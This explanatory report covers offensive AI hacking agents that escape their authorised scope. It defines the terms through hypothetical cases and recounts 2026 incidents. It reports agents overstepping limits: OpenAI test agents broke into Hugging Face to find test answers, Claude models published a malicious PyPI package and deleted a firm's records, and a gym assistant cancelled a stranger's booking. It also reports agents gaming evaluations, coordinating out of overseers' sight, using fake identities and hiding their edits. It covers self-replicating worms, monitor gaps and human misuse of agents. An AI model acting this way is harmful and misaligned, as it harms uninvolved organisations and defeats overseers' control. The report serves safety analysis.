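# Escaped offensive AI agents: misuse, accident or loss of control

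## What counts as an escaped offensive AI agent

An offensive AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and set to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems over many steps. Criminals can use one to break into a company. Security firms sell them for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission so that the client can fix the weaknesses found. Intelligence services can use them too. The operator is the person or organization that launches the agent and gives it its task. The developer is the company that trained the agent's model, and it may also be the operator.

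An offensive AI agent escapes when it acts on or spreads to systems outside its authorised scope, which is the set of systems and actions its operator intended, whether or not anyone wrote it down. "Authorised" here means intended by the operator, so even a thief's agent has an authorised scope, although everything in it is illegal. Some agents escape by breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. An agent launched on the open internet has no sandbox, but it can still escape by moving from the network it was sent to attack into a neighbouring one.

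### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program, usually called a harness or scaffold, runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a record of events so far, runs the command in the model's reply on a real computer, adds the result to the record and repeats the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". The amount of oversight depends largely on the harness, since many harnesses require a person's approval before running a command.

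Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, removed that check. Their harness for commercial models gave the model one tool, a command line, and approved every call automatically. They gave the agent a single prompt with instructions to exploit a named server, extract login credentials and set up a full copy of an AI model and its harness on the captured machine, but did not tell it which flaw to exploit. Credentials matter in such attacks because a password found on one machine often works on the next, and an intruder using a genuine password is hard to tell from the employee it belongs to.

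A good harness can also make up for a weak model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm, malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, built around a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Models of that size tend to lose track of which session belongs to which target and to retry attacks that have already failed, so the harness kept a record of earlier discoveries and supplied techniques that the model lacked. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had seeded with common vulnerabilities. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 of them. The worm generated a new attack for each machine it targeted, whereas older worms such as WannaCry, which spread in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks and could be stopped by patching the flaws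 those attacks used.

### Three ways to exceed the operator's intent

The simplest way for an agent to escape is to attack the wrong target. An agent inside a company's network may find a shared administrator account, or a supplier's remote connection, and follow it into somebody else's systems. The company's machines and its IT contractor's machines can look the same from inside the network, so the boundary has to be set in the prompt, the harness or the network. In one experiment, Air and colleagues had an agent hack along a chain of four machines on three continents. The prompt named only "target-1", and the researchers had edited the address table on each machine so that this name led to the next machine in their chain, whatever the agent's own judgement.

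An agent can also attack the right target by forbidden means. A tester's contract might allow the agent to read a customer database but not alter it, or might rule out anything that could crash a production server. Agents choose their own means all the time, and people use them largely for that reason. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the model files from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine as the researchers expected. Nobody had suggested or forbidden this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious case, in which its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research placed this "on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. Using forbidden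 means is not an escape as long as the agent stays on the systems it was meant to touch, but it often leads to one, as it did in the OpenAI case.

The last way is self-propagation, in which the agent breaks into new machines and starts working copies of itself on them. Sometimes the operator ordered the copying, and only how far it spreads is outside the agent's scope. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a model can replicate when told to, from propensity, whether it tends to try. Their experiments measured only capability. Copying can also spread an operator's mistake. In their chain, each copy received the original prompt along with the software, so a limit the operator had left out of the prompt would have been missing from every copy.

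### Two kinds of copy

How hard it is to stop the copies depends first on where their model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights they publish.

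A copy that relies on a hosted model needs only the harness, the prompt and an access key, but it sends every request to the company that runs the model. If that company recognises the traffic and blocks the account, every copy using the account stops working. A copy that carries the weights is much larger (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model that Air and colleagues replicated) and needs a machine with suitable GPUs. Once transferred, it has "no external dependencies", so no vendor can switch it off, and someone has to find and disable each copy separately.

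This distinction is less clear in practice. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, copies on weak machines, such as small connected devices, sent their requests to copies on captured machines with GPUs. The copies on weak machines were also calling a model hosted elsewhere, but it ran on another victim's computer, so no company could revoke their access.

An agent running on a company's hosted model can also install a separate agent that runs on an open model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cannot copy its own weights, because it has no access to them, so Air and colleagues gave it the weights of an open model from the Qwen family to install instead. In 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse the task, it hacked the target and left a working Qwen replica there. If Anthropic had then cut off the account, the original agent would have stopped but the Qwen replicas would not. The targets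 were easy, with a single flaw each and no defensive software, and the agent knew the address in advance. An attacker on the real internet would have to find reachable machines with suitable GPUs, which Air and colleagues think is the main obstacle at present.

### One escape, three operators

In a hypothetical case, an operator launches an agent against one manufacturer of machine parts. Three days later, copies of the agent are running on 400 machines in 60 organisations that the operator never named as targets.

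The pace is fast but plausible. Going from one machine to 400 takes between eight and nine doublings, or one roughly every eight hours. Air and colleagues found that a single replication took 30 to 60 minutes when the agent already had the target's address. Guan and colleagues' worm, which had to find its own targets, doubled only about once every day and a half on average over the week, although its network of just 33 machines limited how far it could spread.

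The technical facts stay the same in all three versions of the example, and only the operator changes:

- **Case A:** the operator is a criminal who wants a ransom from the manufacturer.
- **Case B:** the operator is an authorised security tester, whom the manufacturer hired under a contract that covers its own systems and no one else's.
- **Case C:** the operator is a state agency that wanted quiet access to the manufacturer's designs.

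None of the three meant to attack the other 60 organisations. The criminal might not mind the extra victims, or might mind very much because 60 victims attract more police attention than one. An administrator at one of the 60 would see the same files and network traffic in each case, and might be unable to tell which case it was.

### Misuse, accident, misalignment, loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same thing "malicious use". An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by error, faulty design or poor containment. By these definitions, the attack on the manufacturer in Case A is plainly misuse, and the spread in Case B looks like an accident. The spread in Case A is harder to classify because a person intended to cause harm but did not intend the spread.

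A model is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not want. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the intentions a model violates may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For an offensive agent, the choice among these matters a great deal. While the agent in Case A is robbing the manufacturer, it does what the criminal wants but presumably not what the developer wants. When it moves on to the 60 others, it departs from the wishes of both. In Case B, much depends on what the tester told the agent. There is more reason to call it misaligned if it had the list of permitted systems and went past it than if it never received the list.

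Loss of control broadly means that people cannot reliably direct or stop an AI system, but the details are unsettled. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature, found no agreed definition that policymakers could use, and proposed degrees of severity instead.

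Some definitions of loss of control are loose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes any system that its developers can no longer reliably predict or steer. Taken literally, that might cover any open-weight model that a stranger has downloaded and is using. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to risks from people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stricter. Its glossary requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and another passage requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the latter wording as its own definition because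 it reserves the term for catastrophes, which need a different kind of emergency planning.

Suppose the 60 organisations can clean all 400 machines within a month, at a cost they can bear. For most of that month nobody can reliably direct the copies or shut them all down, so the European wording seems to fit. The Safety Report's wording does not seem to fit, because there is a clear path to ending the episode.

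The labels overlap because they describe different things. Misuse and accident concern what people intended, misalignment concerns whether the model does what somebody wanted, and loss of control concerns whether anyone can still stop it. Case A could be misuse at launch, misalignment when the agent leaves the manufacturer's network and, on the looser definitions, loss of control by the third day. Case B could be an accident and a loss of control at once. Case C is hard to label from the start, because the agency would call its operation lawful and the manufacturer would call it an attack. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) treats a self-replicating agent of military design as a "qualitatively new loss-of-control scenario", even though people would have built it to spread and survive removal.

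### What hangs on the choice

A funder who regards the event as misuse would probably fund different research from one who regards it as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts research into policy areas, and the 400 machines could fall under at least four of them, which share some methods. The priorities for cyber misuse include faster patching and detecting coordinated attack campaigns. Those for AI agents include sandboxing and ways to intervene while an agent is running, and those for open-weight models include filtering dangerous material out of training data. The area for loss of control starts with tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

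The label also affects who responds. The police would handle Case A, while Case C would soon involve foreign ministries. Case B might stay with the tester, its client and the incident teams of the 60 organisations. In September 2026, FBI director Kash Patel suggested to a congressional hearing that the bureau would scrutinise only models created with the intent of committing a crime, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Under that approach, the FBI would be unlikely to scrutinise a developer whose lawful model ended up inside the agent in Case A or Case B.

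It might still have to pay. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told the same outlet that a tiger's owner is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked, whatever the owner intended, though he hesitated to equate AI models with tigers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has told lawmakers that he opposes a liability exemption for AI labs. In Case B, the 60 organisations could try to recover their costs from the tester, the manufacturer that hired it or the developer of the model, and each would have reasons to prefer a different account of what happened.

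## The incidents of 2026 in which hacking agents reached real targets

The best-documented escapes so far have involved authorised testers, as in Case B. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations or people. These testers had no client, unlike the one in Case B, and were measuring how well the models could hack practice targets. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, to prove that it got in.

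### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and a vulnerability in it, which the agent has to exploit to get the flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes that should have kept the agents off the internet. The agents could still install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network, and that server fetched packages from outside for them.

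According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the problems with that server began in May, when agents in unrelated training runs started leaving notes for one another on it and some used it to get online. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server, and on 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked it out. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws that the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The company now accepts that some of these early signs could have prompted a faster response.

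The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents that should have been unable to contact each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task began leaving messages on the package server by creating folders with the messages as their names. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had invited METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, to study what the agents did.

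Agents also reached the public internet on 8 July, through another flaw in the package server. Two days later, one of them found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Hugging Face's servers process datasets that users upload, and early on 11 July an agent uploaded one that made a server reveal internal information. Later that day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one).

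Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI found that by then they had run code on 41 of the production workers that handle datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, its private network and its staff messaging platform.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted can differ because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over nearly four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. For roughly the first two days, the agents worked from outside Hugging Face, in a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. They then spent about two and a half days in Hugging Face's own systems.

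The timeline also describes the intruder as a single agent, which is how it looked to the victim. METR, which could read the agents' records, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board up to 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted the answers.

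The known harm was small compared with the access the agents had gained. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. They had also read some technical records of search queries. Nobody found any tampering with Hugging Face's public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials. The agents had used other outsiders' property along the way, including the Modal customer's container and a user account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no evidence that they had affected Organization 1 beyond that account, and Modal confirmed that its platform was intact.

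Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent had carried out the entire attack, using a model the company had not identified. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

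On 17 July, OpenAI, not yet aware that its own agents were responsible for the breach, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research network, where agents in later test runs had taken control of part of its infrastructure. While investigating this on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at Organization 1. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended. The alert that led to the discovery concerned a different intrusion, so it is hard to say how long OpenAI would have taken to find out if its agents had not also attacked its own network.

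### What METR could and could not examine

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from METR, which had unusually wide but limited access. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR estimates that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

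OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators did not assess whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had closed off access to it, and they had to request data from OpenAI's staff rather than retrieve it directly. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

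Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes that sometimes took the investigators a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that some of its summaries were deliberately misleading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries the agents had falsified, though all the examples METR found were small and obvious tests.

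The counts of agents and messages come fairly directly from server records, so they are probably more reliable than the stories about individual agents, many of which METR's investigators received as summaries written by another AI.

### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cyber tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access, and Claude had broken into real systems in six of them.

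All six took place in test environments from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not have to break through a barrier.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company whose web domain happened to match the name of the fictional target. Claude took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic rated the impact of this incident the most serious of the three. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

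In another run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their software. In the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed the package, 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. The scanner leaked credentials, and Claude used them to get into the company's database. Claude had not known the company existed when it published the package.

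The last of the six runs involved an internal research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations it had identified as victims. Neither had noticed anything.

The first search, which relied on an AI agent to look for suspicious transcripts, also missed a fourth incident. In August, while assembling material for a separate METR investigation, staff found a batch of transcripts that the agent had overlooked. It included a run from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. This brought the total to seven runs, and the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million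 transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also checked its own sandboxes, as distinct from Irregular's test environments. In a 31 August follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had found no recent evaluation in which a model broke out of these sandboxes to reach outside systems. Models had used various misconfigurations but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox.

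### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI set seven models a capture-the-flag challenge on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. The agents were allowed to use the internet, mainly so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

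That agent tried to plant malicious code in a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run the contents. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

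AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had only general network monitoring, which picked up the traffic after the fact. Monitoring the agents themselves might have caught the behaviour earlier. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being careful.

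AISI stresses that no agent broke out of the sandbox separating the test from its other systems. The agents still escaped by using a permitted connection against people who had nothing to do with the test.

The report came out on 4 August, and on 23 October Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), an analysis of Mythos 5's part in the events.

AISI's rate of ten in 122 runs, or about one in twelve, is not comparable with the rate of one in about 23,500 from Anthropic's first review. Every AISI run had a working internet connection, and in some of them a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Anthropic counted every run in which internet access was possible, a much broader group. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often such agents would stray in ordinary use.

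### Meta and Moonshot

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. According to the company's statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Meta did not name the victim. Jyoti Mann of The Information reported, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Soon afterwards, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned in a letter whether Meta's sandboxing and detection of unusual activity were adequate.

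Irregular told Reuters that the Meta case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking. Because Irregular also built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, the Meta case does not show that several testing companies made the same mistake independently. It does add evidence of what another developer's model will do with an open connection.

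The evidence about Moonshot is weaker because the main account comes from an outside tester. In early August, the American start-up Frontier Security said that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment developed by AISI (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*). The model had reached GitHub during the test. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Liz Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the test environment's configuration was to blame. Reaching GitHub is also much less serious than breaking into it, so this case should not be counted with the intrusions at Hugging Face and the other companies.

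### Lesser incidents in October

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, most of them milder, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that it considered these cases much less severe than its earlier security incidents.

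The form that attracted most attention was a Philadelphia police form on a site about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July the model filled in the form, suggesting that it might have information about one of the murders. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Nobody had asked the model to hack anything, so it was not an offensive agent, but the case shows that a model can act on outsiders' systems during ordinary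 tests and that its developer may not find out for weeks.

### Operators and spread

Nobody reported agents copying themselves across the internet in any of these incidents, which is an important difference from the hypothetical case. Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped the lab, but that worm copied itself onto the machines it entered. OpenAI's agents installed a small remote-control program on Hugging Face's workers, and the agents controlling it ran in OpenAI's test environment. The group of attackers grew because OpenAI launched more test runs on 10 and 11 July and the new agents found the message board. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, the malicious package reached 15 systems because those systems installed it, and it carried no copy of Claude. Anthropic said that Claude had not copied itself out of the test environment in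 any of its first three incidents.

The incidents also provide little evidence about Case A. The operators were all developers or testers with a lawful purpose, and AISI wrote in August that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". Criminals and other hostile operators do use these models. In a threat intelligence report published in September, Anthropic (2026) described cases of people abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and tried to measure how much speed, scale and depth the model added to their attacks. This is a separate question from whether an agent went further than its operator wanted.

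A criminal whose agent attacked unintended targets would have little reason to tell anyone, and those victims would probably take it for an ordinary attack. Hugging Face similarly took its incident for an ordinary attack at first. In its disclosure of 16 July, it discussed whether the "attacker" had used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, and did not suggest that a laboratory test had gone wrong. The connection emerged only because OpenAI had its own records and shared what it found.

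## The case for misuse

In Case A, a criminal sends an agent to extort money from one manufacturer, and copies of it end up in 60 other organisations. On the misuse view, the label covers all 61 victims. The criminal chose to launch a tool for breaking into computers and could foresee that it might break into more of them than planned, so the extra victims are a consequence of that choice. In steps, the argument runs:

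1. The operator deliberately launched an agent to break into computer systems.
2. The attack that the operator planned was itself wrongful.
3. The operator could foresee that the agent might also attack systems outside its authorised scope.
4. The agent would not have harmed the unplanned victims if the operator had not launched it.
5. When someone sets out to do harm, any further harm of the same kind that they could foresee counts as part of the same wrong, even if they did not want it.
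6. The operator therefore misused the agent against the unplanned victims as well as the planned one.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. In the strict sense, "misuse" covers only the attack on the manufacturer. The premise stretches the word to cover harm that the operator risked while deliberately doing wrong. People often talk this way, whatever the legal tests of intent. If an arsonist sets fire to one shop and the whole street burns down, few people would call the other fires an accident.

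### How much an operator can foresee

Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that neither developers nor deployers can entirely foresee what AI systems will do, which weakens the link between a person's intentions and a system's behaviour. This is a difficulty for the argument, but the operator does not have to foresee every step. The criminal in Case A could not have known which 60 organisations the agent would reach, or through which flaws. An operator can much more easily predict that an agent finding its own way through one company's network may end up in another's.

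Operators also have less and less excuse for being surprised. The chain of hacked machines that Air and colleagues described in May 2026 needed only one prompt. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

Still, some operators can foresee more than others. An operator who tells an agent to copy itself wherever it can has practically chosen the spread, while one who gives it a list of permitted addresses and blocks the rest can more plausibly claim that the spread was unexpected. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear* suggests asking what the organisation behind an agent understood about the agent's abilities, what restrictions it set and how it reacted once the risks became apparent. The answers could show that two criminals whose agents did the same damage are not equally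 culpable.

### Cases A and B

The argument is strong in Case A because the criminal meant to harm the manufacturer and used an agent that could easily harm others in the same way. The argument holds even if the criminal wanted fewer victims, because it depends on what the criminal could foresee.

Copying makes Case A slightly harder to classify. Air and colleagues treat people deliberately deploying AI worms as one threat and agents replicating on their own initiative as another. Case A would involve both if the criminal ordered the agent to copy itself inside the manufacturer's network and the copies kept spreading beyond it. The argument for misuse is still fairly strong, because copies ending up in the wrong place is one of the most predictable ways for such an order to go wrong.

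In Case B, the tester also launches an offensive agent deliberately, may well know that it could stray, and causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. But the manufacturer agreed to the attack, so the planned attack was not wrongful and the harm to the other 60 organisations cannot count as part of a larger wrong. Dropping the second premise would not help, because every penetration test that went foreseeably wrong would then be misuse, even if the tester had taken all reasonable precautions. A tester who ignored a known risk was careless, and harm caused by carelessness is normally an accident.

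OpenAI's incident is the closest real parallel to Case B. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring alert led OpenAI staff to discover that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Their knowledge makes the later attack look more foreseeable, but the attack was still not misuse, because the test itself was not wrongful.

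Case B could still become misuse if the tester noticed the spread and let it continue to see what the agent would find. The intrusions from then on would be deliberate, and the contract with the manufacturer would not cover them.

### Attacks that people already run with agents

Hostile operators have already used AI agents in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

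Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing exploits and testing stolen passwords. The operators got it to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example of an intrusion, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. This was little supervision, but enough to make the operator responsible for the attack.

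Claude also reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors could also make an escape harder to notice, because an operator who relies on an agent's reports may be wrong about which systems it has entered.

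By the time of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, criminals, political activists and lone individuals were working in much the same way. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. How tightly the operators defined those targets varied a great deal:

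- A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel, and in the group's automated reconnaissance each round of findings added targets for the next.
- Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters often gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.
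- A Russian-speaking criminal kept a file for each target that set out the agents' scope, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

These differences affect what counts as an escape. If the operator lets the agent add targets, new victims may fall within its authorised scope, in which case attacking them is plain misuse. The Russian-speaking criminal's agents had narrower limits, so they could have escaped by attacking a company that was not in the file. Anthropic does not report that they did, and the software provider's 200 customers were victims the affiliate wanted.

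Other companies also report growing criminal use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. Google also identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes another case, from the second quarter of 2026, in which a suspected criminal who had broken into a cloud environment used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to build and run a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours.

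It is harder to say how common such attacks are. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and it sees only what people do with Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the account holders (560) used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that posed a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Microsoft said in April 2026, in *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface*, that attacks typically still had a person in the loop.

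There is good evidence that people deliberately launch harmful attacks with AI agents, and some of them supervise the agents very lightly. None of these accounts describes an agent going further than a hostile operator wanted, so Case A remains an extrapolation from them.

OpenAI warns in its incident report that attackers "will refine and distill offensive agent collectives", or groups of cooperating agents, and that the resulting attacks will be more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, made the same prediction for the near future, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. A criminal who launched such a group would probably know less about what each agent was doing than a criminal with a single agent. A defender of the misuse label would answer that the criminal accepted this when launching the group.

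### The assistant that hacked a gym

An AI agent can break into a system even when its operator is not hostile and does not want anything hacked. In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, asked his AI assistant to book gym classes for him. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program that lets people give tasks to an AI model through a messaging app. It found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him to the top. The assistant replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the list, which moved Bird up to third.

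Bird says he never meant to remove anyone. He asked the assistant to undo the cancellation, but it could not, and he then had it report the flaw to the gym. The story rests largely on his own account. He has since deleted his blog post about it and declined a BBC interview. The BBC's report appears in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

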